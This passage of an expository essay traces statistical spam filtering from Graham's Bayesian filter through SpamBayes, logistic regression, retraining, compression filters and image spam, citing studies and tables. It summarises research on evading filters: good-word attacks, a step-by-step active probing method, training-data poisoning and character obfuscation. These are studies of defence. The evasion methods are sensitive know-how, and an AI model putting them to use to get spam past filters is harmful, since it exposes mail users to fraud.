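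Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, with no false positives. He had only about 4,000 legitimate messages, too few to rule out a low false positive rate. A filter that wrongly caught one legitimate message in every 1,300 would still have about a 5% chance of catching none in 4,000.

The larger problem is that the results came mostly from one man's mail. Graham worried in *Plan for Spam FAQ* that his mail might be especially easy to filter, because his legitimate mail was full of references to programming and much of his spam came from companies that hardly disguised it. He got similar results on one other collection of spam, but it included no legitimate mail, so he could not check for false positives.

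In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, a talk given the following January, Graham (2003) compared his results with those of Pantel and Lin, who had presented a Bayesian filter at the same 1998 conference as Sahami and colleagues. Pantel and Lin's filter caught only 92% of spam and wrongly caught 1.16% of legitimate mail. Graham suggested several reasons, including its small training set of 160 spam and 466 legitimate messages. He thought the most important was that Pantel and Lin had ignored the headers.

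By then he had also made his tokens more specific. The first version gave every form of "free" a spam probability of .76. The new one distinguished words by their capitals, exclamation marks and the part of the message where they appeared, so "FREE" in the subject line got .9999 and "free" in the body got .65. This increased the vocabulary from about 23,000 tokens to about 187,000. Many exact forms were now too rare to have their own probability, so the filter used the figure for a simpler form. If it had no figure for "free!" in a subject line, for example, it might use the one for "free".

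In one month, Graham's new filter let through 4 of about 1,750 spam messages and produced three false positives. Two were newsletters from companies he had bought things from, but the third was a real message from someone in Egypt, written entirely in capitals. The original filter, which ignored capitalization, would have let it through. Overall, Graham counted five false positives in about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%, and warned against trusting a rate from such a small sample.

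### Whether the method was Bayesian

Graham did not claim to have invented anything, and said he was surprised by how well such a simple method worked. Other programmers quickly copied it. Mozilla added basic junk-mail classification to its free mail program, and Graham's FAQ listed nine Bayesian filters for Microsoft Outlook alone. Hindle's *An Introduction to the Spambayes Project* describes SpamBayes, a free filter, as one of many projects that Graham's essay inspired.

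Some of these programmers found problems with the mathematics. Slashdot's *More on Bayesian Spam Filtering* (2002) reported that Gary Robinson, an expert on systems that pool people's preferences, argued that Graham's method was not Bayesian at all. Tim Peters, who worked on what became SpamBayes, had shown in August 2002 that Graham's formula matches naive Bayes only if half of all mail is spam. If a user gets two legitimate messages for every spam, the odds that the message in the table is spam should be half as high, and its probability falls from .90 to .82. Peters suspected that Graham's doubling of the legitimate counts made up for this.

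This criticism seems fairly minor. Graham deliberately left out the share of mail that was spam because it changed from hour to hour. Robinson later made the same choice in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, so that a message would not seem more likely to be spam just because its recipient got a lot of it.

The treatment of rare words was a more practical problem. Graham noticed that "dalco" had occurred 3 times in his spam and "optmails", inside web addresses, 1,223 times. Neither had occurred in his legitimate mail, so his first algorithm gave both .99. Robinson's solution was to start with a guess x and move away from it as evidence accumulates:

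f = (s × x + n × p) / (s + n)

Here p is the probability from the counts, n is the number of messages that contained the word, and s is the weight given to the guess. Robinson suggested starting with s = 1 and x = .5. If each occurrence was in a separate message, "dalco" gets .875 and "optmails" gets .9996. Both scores are much closer to what the evidence supports.

The assumption that words occur independently did more damage. In Graham's collection, "sex" had a spam probability of 97% and "sexy" 99%, and his formula gave 99.97% for a message with both. But the two words tend to occur together, so the second adds less evidence than the formula assumes. The SpamBayes developers had the same problem with HTML. Formatted messages contain many codes that usually appear together, and the filter counted each one as separate evidence, which penalised legitimate formatted mail. The developers eventually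 removed most of the HTML.

As SpamBayes' *Background Reading* explains, Graham's formula gave nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1, even when the score was wrong. Robinson replaced it with the statistician R. A. Fisher's test for combining results. The test calculates the probability that a random collection of words would point so strongly in one direction. The filter runs it once for signs of legitimate mail, giving H, and once for signs of spam, giving S. Each number is close to 0 when the message has many of the signs being tested for. The final score is (1 + H − S)/2, so a message with strong evidence on both sides scores about .5.

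SpamBayes marked such messages as "unsure" and left them for the user to judge. One example is a spam message that a friend forwards with a comment, a kind that Sahami and colleagues' filter had misclassified. Users generally agreed that the "unsure" messages were hard to classify.

In *realization of mistakes*, Peters (2002) reported that Graham's scoring method lost a "death match" between the scoring methods. SpamBayes' developers kept a change only if tests showed that it improved the results, and many clever ideas failed. Graham had hoped that pairs of words would make his filter more accurate. According to *Introducing myself*, a post on the project's mailing list, filters that used phrases learned faster at first, but filters that used single words soon caught up and then did better.

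The project's standard test divided a collection of mail into batches, trained the filter on all but one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each batch. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2006) pointed out that such tests assume spam does not change over time. They can show which formula sorts a given collection best, but not how long it will keep working once spammers respond. Sahami and colleagues' tests were more realistic in this respect because they used only mail that arrived after the training messages.

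Old mail could also mislead the filter. When several SpamBayes users trained it on recent spam and old legitimate mail, it quickly learned to treat any message dated 2001 as legitimate.

### Setting the weights together

Naive Bayes works out the weight of each word separately, from that word's own counts. Logistic regression uses the same kind of sum but chooses all the weights together, so that the total fits the training examples as well as possible:

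log odds of spam = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the message contains that word and 0 if not, and each w is a weight the program learns. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and two words always appear together, each ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Naive Bayes counts the evidence twice and gets odds of 100 to 1 that a message with both words is spam. Logistic regression can divide the weight between the two words and get the correct odds of 10 to 1.

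A simple way to find the weights is to go through the labelled messages one at a time and adjust the weights a little after each. The change is proportional to the error, which for a spam message is 1 minus the predicted probability of spam. The hive inspection email in the first section had a spam probability of .2, so once a user reports it, its error is .8 and the weights of all its words rise noticeably. An advertisement for Viagra that already scores .99 has an error of .01, so it barely changes the weights. Naive Bayes would instead add one to the count for each word in either message.

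A support vector machine also gives each word a weight. It treats each message as a point in a space with one dimension per word, and chooses the weights that define the boundary with the widest gap between spam and legitimate mail. Only the messages nearest the boundary determine its position, so adding a thousand copies of an obvious advertisement would not move it. In 1998, Sahami and colleagues recommended trying this method.

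In 2007 Microsoft researchers wrote that logistic regression and support vector machines could halve the amount of spam that got past a filter, compared with naive Bayes. They gave no details of the test behind this figure, and the figure does not cover false positives. Halving the missed spam would be a large improvement for users, but if naive Bayes missed 5% of spam, the newer methods would still miss 2.5%.

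The newer methods need more computing, because the program may have to adjust hundreds of thousands of weights many times. Microsoft's later filter, SmartScreen, checked for more than 500,000 characteristics, a thousand times as many as the 1998 filter. But by 2007 the company could train a new filter on more than a million messages in about an hour, so it no longer had to leave a filter unchanged for months.

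## The case for retraining: word salad and the answer to it

Once filters learned from words, spammers could leave the sales pitch as it was and add random or innocent words to shift the message's statistics in its favour. These added words are called word salad. The main answer to it was retraining the filter on newly labelled mail.

### One word among fifteen

In Graham's mixed example, the message containing "madam" and "republic", the log odds of the fifteen tokens added up to +2.23, a spam probability of about .90. If the sender had added one word with a spam probability of .01, it would have replaced "valuable", the token among the fifteen with a probability closest to .5. Replacing the +1.54 from "valuable" with −4.60 would have lowered the total to −3.91, a spam probability of about .02, and the message would have gone to the inbox.

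A second word of this kind would help less than the first, because it would replace "very", which already counted in the message's favour. Most spam was also harder to disguise than this example, because all fifteen tokens were typically at .99. The added words would then have to take eight of the fifteen places to change the verdict.

Spammers have trouble finding words that score .01. Graham described one spam message that got past his filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris", which all scored .01 in his mail. He wrote about programming and had a friend called Morris. He pointed out that for most people those words would be neutral, and the filter would probably have caught the message from the rest of its text.

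Words picked at random from a dictionary don't work nearly as well. Graham's filter gave unknown words a spam probability of .4, which is too close to .5 to displace stronger evidence, so most rare words would have no effect. Some would make the message look more like spam. If a rare word has appeared in five earlier word salads and never in the user's own mail, the filter gives it .99.

Graham-Cumming (2006) noticed in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that opinions on how well word salad worked seemed to depend on what people were selling. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said that added words could defeat a Bayesian one. Process Software and Graham, who had Bayesian filters, said that the trick hardly worked. Graham-Cumming had a stake too, since he worked on POPFile, a free Bayesian filter, but he had tested the trick by attacking his own program.

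### Guessing the good words

Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile at a conference in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he also put a web bug in each message, a remote image that lets the sender detect when the message has been opened. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the results to identify which added words had worked. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get a spam message through.

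The attack takes 10,000 messages, which is too many to be worth sending for one sale. It also fails if the recipient's mail program doesn't load remote images, because the web bug then sends nothing back. The attack makes more sense against a filter that thousands of people share, because the spammer can use the same words on all of them.

The same year, Wittel and Wu tried a simpler improvement in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They took a very short advertisement for a spyware remover and added 10 to 400 words from either a dictionary or a list of common English words. They trained two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on mail from public collections, then ran 1,000 versions of the advertisement for each length through both.

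CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes did much worse.

| Words added | Dictionary words: versions SpamBayes passed as legitimate | Common words: versions SpamBayes passed as legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| 100 | 0 of 1,000 | 943 of 1,000 |
| 200 | 269 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 400 | 858 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

With 50 common words, SpamBayes already marked 984 of the 1,000 versions as "unsure". Common words were therefore about four times as effective as dictionary words. They also aren't personal, which counts against Graham's argument that spammers would have to know each recipient's vocabulary.

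Graham-Cumming reports that other people criticised the test because the messages had hardly any headers. Bayesian filters get a lot of their evidence from headers, so SpamBayes would probably have done better on real mail. Wittel and Wu also used only one advertisement, and they could not firmly explain why the two filters differed so much.

Wittel and Wu tried a small amount of retraining. When they added the original advertisement to SpamBayes' training mail, 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words added still got through. This is unsurprising, because the original advertisement contained none of the added words. To counter the attack, the filter would have to learn from messages that included them, and Wittel and Wu left that test to others.

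### Half a million Hotmail messages

Lowd and Meek ran that test in 2005 in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They call word salad a "good word attack" when it is made of words that the target filter associates with legitimate mail. Meek worked at Microsoft, and the data came from Hotmail users who had volunteered to label some of the messages they received.

Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which for this task is the same as logistic regression. They tested both on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May. The filters had just under 290,000 features available.

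The researchers set each filter's threshold so that it treated 10% of legitimate mail as spam. That would be a terrible rate for a working filter, but part of it came from labeling mistakes, since volunteers click the wrong button or disagree about what spam is. The filters were easier to beat when the rate was set at 5%, so a provider with a more cautious threshold would probably have been more exposed than these results suggest.

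At the 10% setting, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it did this by giving some words very large weights, and a spammer can exploit a word whose weight counts heavily toward classifying a message as legitimate. Lowd and Meek compared each word's weight with the total needed to get the median blocked spam message past the filter. The best single word supplied 63% of that total for logistic regression and only 13% for naive Bayes.

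Lowd and Meek first tried passive attacks, in which the spammer guesses without any feedback. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam to both filters. Adding the most frequent words in ordinary English helped, but a spammer usually needed more than 1,000 of them. Words that are frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam worked better, and a spammer can find them by comparing public collections of each. Lowd and Meek compared a month of archived spam with news agency articles from 1987, samples of written and spoken English, and posts from 1992 on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups.

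In an active attack, the spammer has an account behind the filter and can see what happens to his test messages. He can then find good words in three steps.

1. Start with a legitimate message that the filter accepts and a spam message that it blocks.
2. Take words out of the legitimate message one at a time, then add words from the spam message one at a time, until the filter blocks the result. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie on either side of the threshold.
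3. Add each word in the dictionary, one at a time, to the version that the filter only just blocks. Every word that gets it accepted is a good word.

The spammer can also look for the strongest good words. He adds a spam word to the barely blocked message and keeps only the good words that can outweigh it, then repeats this with other spam words. This takes many more tests.

| Attack | Words to get half of blocked spam past naive Bayes | Words to get it past logistic regression |
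|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Makes detection more likely | Makes detection more likely |
| Frequent English words, best source | 898 | 845 |
| Words frequent in English but rare in spam, best source | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by testing | 59, after 3,083 tests | 20, after 4,262 tests |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 29, after 61,982 tests | 9, after 68,987 tests |

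The more accurate filter was therefore easier to beat for a spammer who could test messages against it. Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

Sending about 69,000 test messages would cost only $7 to $35 at the going rate on the spammers' forum, though the spammer would also need a program to check where each one landed. Lowd and Meek thought that 100,000 tests would be reasonable for getting ten million messages past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. This favours Graham's separate filter for every user, which the large webmail providers did not have.

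They also considered some defences that do not change the filter's weights. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but the spammer can copy web paragraphs that contain many of the words he needs. A filter could occasionally give a wrong answer to confuse anyone testing it, but the spammer can repeat each test and take the average. Graham-Cumming thought providers could defeat active attacks by giving spammers no feedback. That is sensible advice for a private mail server, but Hotmail could hardly stop spammers from opening accounts and checking their own inboxes.

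### Retraining on the attacked mail

Frequent retraining was the only remedy that Lowd and Meek found effective. They split their 10,000 test messages in half. In one half, they disguised the spam by adding good words from a list of 1,000 until each message got through or had 100 extra words. They then added this half to the training mail, duplicating it so that the 500,000 older messages would not outweigh it. To test the retrained filter, they disguised the spam in the other half with words from the same list.

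| Filter and attack | Change in spam blocked, before retraining | Change in spam blocked, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, first good words | −62.5% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes, strongest good words | −87.2% | +1.4% |
| Logistic regression, first good words | −99.8% | +0.3% |
| Logistic regression, strongest good words | −99.9% | −0.15% |

All changes are relative to the original filter with no attack. Attacks that had gotten between 63% and nearly 100% of previously blocked spam past the filters had almost no effect after retraining. The retrained filters did about as well on ordinary spam as before.

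Graham's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a word appears in 200 of a user's 4,000 legitimate messages and 10 of 4,000 spam messages, once in each. Its spam probability is .02, which makes it an excellent good word. Spammers discover it, and the user reports 400 new spam messages that contain it. The word is now in 410 of 4,400 spam messages, and its probability rises to .48, which is too close to neutral for it to rank among the fifteen words used to score a message.

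The experiment is seriously limited because the attacker used the same list of words before and after the filter was updated. A real spammer would have run his tests on the new filter and made a new list, which, according to the table, might take three or four thousand more messages. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that they were assuming, and hoping, that a provider could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

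The defender's position was also close to ideal, since he had thousands of labelled, disguised messages before the second attack began. Lowd and Meek chose how many times to duplicate these messages based on results on test data, which may make the figures slightly too good. The experiment, which they called preliminary, shows that retraining can almost completely stop a known attack, but it doesn't show which side wins when both keep adapting.

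### A hundred thousand volunteers

Hotmail provides some evidence about a contest in which both sides kept adapting. Heckerman, who had helped build Microsoft's 1998 filter, described its system with two co-authors in 2007. Every day Hotmail asked more than 100,000 volunteers to label a message from their own mail as spam or good. This gave it fresh examples of both spam and legitimate mail, the second of which trap addresses cannot supply.

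People still did much of the work. If each label took five seconds, the volunteers spent about 140 hours a day labelling, as much as 17 full-time analysts. But they only had to recognise spam in their own mail, which is much easier than writing a pattern that catches it in everyone else's. Labelling by volunteers also partly solves the language problem, because a Portuguese speaker can label Portuguese spam, so no analyst has to read it.

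Heckerman and his co-authors reported that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. They also described techniques that had worked well on a broad range of historical mail, but that spammers adapted to within a week of their deployment at Hotmail. They gave no figures for either claim, but there is some reason to believe them. They had access to one of the world's largest mail systems, and the second claim was unflattering to Microsoft, Hotmail's owner.

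They also found, more encouragingly for defenders, that the age of the mail made no material difference to how well filters did. This came from public trials run by Gordon Cormack, one of the co-authors, in which researchers tested old and new learning methods on old and new mail. Spam was changing quickly, but it was apparently not getting harder to catch for a filter trained on mail of the same period. Heckerman and his co-authors could not tell whether spammers were making progress or just rotating through tricks.

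If spammers were mostly rotating their tactics without improving them, that is the strongest argument for retraining, because a narrow filter can keep up with such an opponent indefinitely as long as someone keeps supplying labels. This explanation fits Lowd and Meek's result that naive Bayes, the oldest and simplest method, recovered from the attacks as fully as logistic regression did.

However, the trials used recorded mail, in which spammers were trying to get past the filters in use at the time, not the ones being tested. If a large provider had adopted one of the tested filters, spammers might have changed the spam that it caught easily. The finding also dates from 2007 or earlier, when most spam still consisted of text that a filter could break into words.

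### How quickly filters age

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how well a filter trained on older messages classifies newer ones. Their results vary widely. The most dramatic come from text messages, which are shorter than email and may change differently.

*SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) trained five conventional classifiers on an old, widely used collection of text messages, then tested them on spam that people reported between 2020 and 2023.

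| Classifier | Spam caught in the old collection | Spam caught from 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 98.0% | 7.2% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 99.9% | 15.2% |
| LightGBM (decision trees that correct one another) | 94.6% | 26.6% |
| Two kinds of neural network | 94.6% | 29.2% |

The classifiers had stopped recognising most spam, but they had not become erratic, since false positives stayed below 2%. A large language model fine-tuned on the same old messages still caught 81% of spam, and 93% when its instructions included five recent examples. Adding those five labelled messages removed more than half of the misses, though it was very little retraining, if it counts as retraining at all.

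The same paper cites an experiment with BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model. A version trained on the old collection fell from 99% accuracy to 60% on recent spam. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) also used BERT, but trained it on messages from 2012 to 2024. That version caught 910 of 913 spam messages from a separate collection made in 2024. The comparison isn't exact, because the test messages differ and the second set contains no legitimate ones. But it suggests that much of the earlier failure came from the training data rather than the model, as a supporter of retraining would expect.

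Email filters seem to age more slowly, at least in one test. Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026), in *AURA*, trained a filter on a large amount of synthetic mail and six collections of real mail from 2010 or earlier. They tested it on spam from 2015 to 2025, taken from the same archive that Guerra and colleagues used for SpamAssassin. The filter caught 95% of the spam from 2015 and 93% of the spam from 2025. On a separate collection of phishing emails, which impersonate someone to steal passwords or money, the rate fell from 97% to 91%.

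A loss of two to six percentage points in ten years is surprisingly small, and there are reasons to doubt it. All the legitimate mail in these tests came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, as did the legitimate mail in one of the largest training collections. The filter may therefore have learned to recognise Enron's office mail and treat nearly everything else as spam. Such a filter would do well on this test but mark most legitimate mail in a modern inbox as spam. The part of the filter that examines links was also trained on phishing links from as late as 2025.

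*Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026) found a moderate decline in phishing detection. Its best method, a random forest, detected 86.3% of the phishing in data from 2016, 83.1% in 2019 and 78.4% in 2021. One of the two other methods lost less than a percentage point between 2016 and 2021. The paper presents these as baseline results without concept drift, so they may mean that newer phishing was harder to detect even for a method that was not out of date. That would count against the idea that spammers only rotate, though data from three years are limited evidence.

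These studies don't contradict Hotmail's experience of spammers adapting within a week, because nobody was trying to beat the filters being studied. The studies measure how much spam changes on its own or in response to other filters. A filter that protects millions of inboxes will lose accuracy faster than an identical one in a laboratory.

### When spammers supply the training data

Retraining lets anyone who can send mail add to the filter's training data, a weakness that fixed rules don't have. Sending messages to corrupt that data is called poisoning.

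Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated this against SpamBayes in their 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They imagined an organisation that retrains one filter about once a week on all its users' mail. The attacker sends messages that each contain a huge list of ordinary words. Users correctly label them as spam, and the retrained filter gives all those words higher spam scores. Legitimate mail uses the same words, so it starts going to the spam folder.

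The researchers began with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. They then added 101 attack messages, or 1% of the total, each containing the 90,000 most common words on Usenet. The attack didn't require any mislabeled messages. The retrained filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Most users would turn off a filter like that and then see all the spam.

These messages would be hard to overlook, though, since 204 of them contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. A large provider's training set would also be harder to fill. Hotmail handled four billion messages a day, so 100,000 labels covered about one message in 40,000. To supply 1% of the labels, an attacker would have to send roughly 40 million messages a day, each with about half a megabyte of words. A big botnet could send that many short messages, but messages this long would total about 20 terabytes a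 day. An attacker who got his own accounts among the volunteers might need far fewer messages.

A targeted version of the attack is more worrying because it needs much less text than a whole dictionary and harms only one message, so the victim may never notice. A company that wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing the rival's name, its products and other words the bid is likely to use. Nelson and colleagues simulated this with 300 attack messages against a mailbox of 5,000. Even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets, though they tested only 20.

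One of the two defences Nelson and colleagues tested checks the effect of each new message before the filter learns from it. It trains a small filter with and without the message, compares the results on 50 other messages, and rejects the new message if it makes the results too much worse. The defence caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the targeted attack, because the damage shows up only on a message that has not yet arrived.

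The other defence adjusts the thresholds after each retraining, on the theory that poisoning raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together. With this defence, no legitimate mail went to the spam folder, but the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", so the user would have to sort it by hand.

Word salad can cause milder poisoning as a side effect. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam that a filter trained on. The share of blocked messages that were legitimate rose from 16% to 33% in one test and from 6% to 16% in another. They suggested ignoring common words or treating them as neutral, since an attacker can guess them for any recipient.

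Graham-Cumming also invented a poisoning attack. He sent a filter spam messages that each contained one random string of letters, to dilute the evidence from real spam words. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 real spam messages through, or more than 3,000 for each success. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or possible to defeat.

Five months later he found a much easier attack on his own program. POPFile counted every repetition of a word as new evidence, and Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) exploited this in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*. They took a pharmacy advertisement that POPFile rated as spam at odds of about 5,800 to 1 and added the word "one" 1,000 times. "One" was nearly neutral, with a spam probability of .46, so each copy reduced the odds by only 13%. But a thousand copies reduced them by a factor of about 10⁶², and the message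 got through.

Correcting the mistake made POPFile worse at filtering. When the user marked such a message as spam, POPFile added 1,000 to the repeated word's spam count. Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent three spam messages with "thanks", "next" and "end" repeated in this way. After the user corrected all three, POPFile classified a friendly note from a real correspondent as spam.

The obvious fix is to limit how many times the filter counts the same word in one message, as SpamBayes already did. A person had to think of this change to the filter's design, because retraining can adjust the weight of each word but not the way the filter counts words.

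### Splitting a message into parts

A different answer to word salad is to judge parts of a message separately. In most attacks the spammer leaves the sales pitch intact, and the message gets through because the filter scores the pitch together with the innocent words. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (*A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, 2008) built filters that split each message into segments and treat it as spam if at least one segment looks like spam.

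They tried four ways of dividing messages. The simplest was to cut each message in half, since spammers tend to put the word salad at the beginning or the end. The most successful method ignored position and sorted the words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail and neutral ones. The good words a spammer adds then end up in a different group from the sales pitch, so they can't cancel it.

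Jorgensen and colleagues sorted 36,674 messages by date into 11 batches, then trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the spam in the test batches.

| Filter | Spam caught, no attack | Spam caught, 500 good words in half of the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Segments by type of word | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
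| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Since half of the spam had no added words, a result of 50% means that nearly all the disguised messages got through. Sorting by type of word prevented most of the damage without retraining on attacked mail. But when there was no attack, this method missed 3.7% of spam, more than twice as much as logistic regression did. The researchers also set every filter so that one in ten of the messages it blocked was legitimate, which is far too many for ordinary use.

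A spammer can adapt to these filters too. When Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the good words through the text instead of adding them at the end, the filter that split each message in half caught only 50.6% of the spam. Against an attacker who knew exactly which messages the filter was trained on and which words it used, even the best version caught only 74% of spam, and 23% of the messages it blocked were legitimate.

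The researchers tried making logistic regression ignore innocent words altogether. Adding such words then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 72% of spam. Although spammers can use innocent words to disguise spam, those words are also useful evidence that a message is legitimate.

Jorgensen and colleagues also ran a variation of Lowd and Meek's retraining experiment. Adding 10 good words to half of the training spam weakened the attack on almost every filter. With 30, the added words began to make disguised spam easier to catch, because the filters had learned to treat them as signs of spam. But Jorgensen and colleagues stressed that this works only when new spam uses the same good words as the training spam. The segment filter doesn't depend on that, so it could at least help until new labels arrive.

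### Waiting for labels

Even a provider that can retrain in an hour has to wait for examples of the new spam. The hive inspection fraud in the first section went to two million people. If they had all been Hotmail users in 2007, and the volunteers' labels had been a random sample of the day's mail, the mailing would have produced about 50 labels. The first ten thousand copies would have produced, on average, a quarter of a label.

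A spammer can finish long before that. At the rate Kreibich and colleagues measured for the Storm botnet, 1,000 hijacked computers could send all two million copies in about 13 minutes. Retraining would then be too late for the hive message, though not for Friday's chimney version. Trap addresses and users who report spam without being asked can provide examples sooner, but the filter can't learn from a message until someone has received it.

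Retraining therefore works best against spammers who reuse their material. They can't keep sending a successful message for weeks, and each new version takes some effort to write. Retraining helps less against a fraudulent email written for one company's accountant, which produces at most one labeled example, probably after the accountant has paid.

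## Obfuscation and image spam: the case for a filter that sees what the reader sees

Retraining changes the weight a filter gives a word, but that doesn't help if the filter never finds the word. Someone who opens an email sees the page the mail program draws, while the filter works on the code behind that page, which it splits into tokens. Spammers exploit this difference through obfuscation, which means writing a message that a person can read but the filter cannot.

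### Disguised words

The simplest disguise is a misspelling. The Russian security company Kaspersky (2006) gives "ouxomVjlAGRA" as an example from that year's spam. A reader can pick out the name of the drug, but a filter that splits text at spaces treats the whole string as a single new token, which Graham's filter would in effect ignore.

Retraining on a new spelling helps only if spammers use it again. Suppose each of the six letters in "Viagra" has four possible stand-ins. Counting the letter itself, that makes 5⁶, or 15,625, spellings. Hotmail's volunteers would have labeled about 50 messages from a mailing of two million, and almost every one would have had a different spelling.

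Look-alike characters are harder for a reader to notice. Computers store characters as numbers, and the Latin "a" (97) and the Cyrillic "а" (1072) look the same in most fonts. A word filter therefore treats a word with one Cyrillic letter swapped in as a new word, though it usually looks unchanged to a reader. A spammer can also put an invisible character in the middle of a word.

HTML, the language of web pages and formatted email, allows other disguises. A mail program displays both of these as "free":

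`fr<!-- x -->ee`

`fr&#101;e`

The first contains a comment, a note in the code that the program doesn't display. The second replaces an "e" with its character code.

Researchers at Microsoft counted both tricks in the spam sent to Hotmail. Character codes fell from 5% of spam in 2003 to 0% in 2004. Splitting words with comments and other HTML tags rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

The difference comes from how easily a filter can recognise each trick. Legitimate mail rarely contains an ordinary letter written as a code, so the code is good evidence of spam, whatever word it hides. Spammers gave up using these codes shortly after Microsoft and others began to detect them. But legitimate mail is full of comments and tags, and some fall inside words, for example where a designer has enlarged the first letter. Spammers also had many tags to choose from. To find the hidden word reliably,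 a filter would have had to work out what the page looked like, which took too much computing for a busy mail server.

These figures are better evidence that detection made spammers abandon a trick than Guerra and colleagues had for HTML tricks, because Microsoft knew when it had started looking for the codes. But the comparison covers only two tricks over two years.

A filter can easily undo some of the splitting by deleting comments before it cuts the text into tokens. But it can't safely delete every tag. If "free" and "delivery" are in neighbouring cells of a table, deleting the tags between them produces "freedelivery", which the reader never sees. The filter therefore has to treat each tag the way the mail program does.

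The natural remedy is to have the filter examine the message as it appears to the reader. On this view, filters fell behind because they perceived messages poorly, and they could catch up without understanding what messages mean. If a filter can read a message as well as a person can, disguised words give the spammer no advantage over plain ones, which a trained filter handles well. The filter could also stay narrow, since recognising a word in odd lettering is a much smaller task than judging whether an offer is honest.

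### Filters that ignore word boundaries

One way round disguised words is to stop looking for words. A compression program shortens a file by predicting each character from the ones before it. If it gave probability p to the character that actually came next, storing that character takes −log₂ p bits, so good predictions make short files. A compression-based filter builds one model from spam and another from legitimate mail, and computes how long a new message would be under each:

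L = −Σ log₂ P(character | preceding characters)

The filter assigns the message to the class with the smaller L. Suppose it has reached "v.i.a." in a message. A model trained on spam containing many dotted words might give "g" a probability of .5 as the next letter, while the model of legitimate mail gives it .01. That single character favours spam by 5.6 bits, or odds of 50 to 1, even if this exact spelling has never occurred before.

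In Cormack's public trials, a compression-based filter did better than conventional learning filters, an unexpected result that researchers could not fully explain. The best version predicted single bits, so it did not depend on words.

The method suited personal filters better than those of large providers, because its models were large and could contain pieces of their training mail. A company that trained one on many users' mail would risk exposing that mail to others.

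A compression model also doesn't work from the text the reader sees. It treats "fr&#101;e" and "free" as different strings, and it catches the disguised version because spammers used similar codes in earlier messages that somebody labeled. The method tolerates small variations better than a word filter does, but it still needs retraining when spammers invent a new kind of disguise.

### The message becomes a picture

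Instead of disguising words, spammers could send the sales pitch as a picture of text and surround it with random or innocent words. In 2006, Kaspersky found image spam padded with passages from popular websites, which left the filter only the padding to analyze.

At first, spammers usually kept the picture on a web server and put a link to it in the message. This saved them bandwidth, because most recipients never opened the message and so never fetched the picture. Many email providers responded by blocking images from the web but still allowed pictures inside the message, so spammers put them there.

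Every copy of a mailing carried the same picture, so providers began matching images. The simplest method computes a short fingerprint of a known spam image and blocks any message whose image has the same fingerprint. Changing one pixel changes the fingerprint, so spammers wrote software that made every copy different by adding dots or changing the background and font. According to Kaspersky, they also rotated images at random angles and cut them into pieces that the HTML reassembled on screen.

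Spammers had tried varying their images in 2003 and 2004 but found it took too much computing. Kaspersky thinks they concentrated on sending faster in 2005, hoping to finish before filters could react, and returned to images when filters began reacting sooner. The share of image spam then rose quickly. Fumera, Pillai and Roli report in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (2006) that 4% of the spam in their mailboxes carried images between October 2004 and August 2005, and 25% between April and August 2006.

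Some defenders tried looser matching. *The medium or the message? (2006)* describes comparing two images by how much of the picture each colour covers. If a spammer scatters 600 coloured dots over a picture of 120,000 pixels, the proportions change by only half a percentage point, so the filter can still recognise the picture. But a new background colour changes the proportions completely, and spammers were soon varying backgrounds too.

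### Reading the pictures

Fumera and his colleagues at the University of Cagliari tried the more direct approach of reading the text. They ran commercial text-recognition software on each image and passed the words it found to a support vector machine trained on ordinary email text. The table gives the share of image spam that the filter missed at three limits on false positives.

| Limit on false positives | Text of the message only | Message and image text | Image text only |
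|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.9% | 25.3% | 19.0% |
| 3% | 14.3% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 3.8% | 4.8% |

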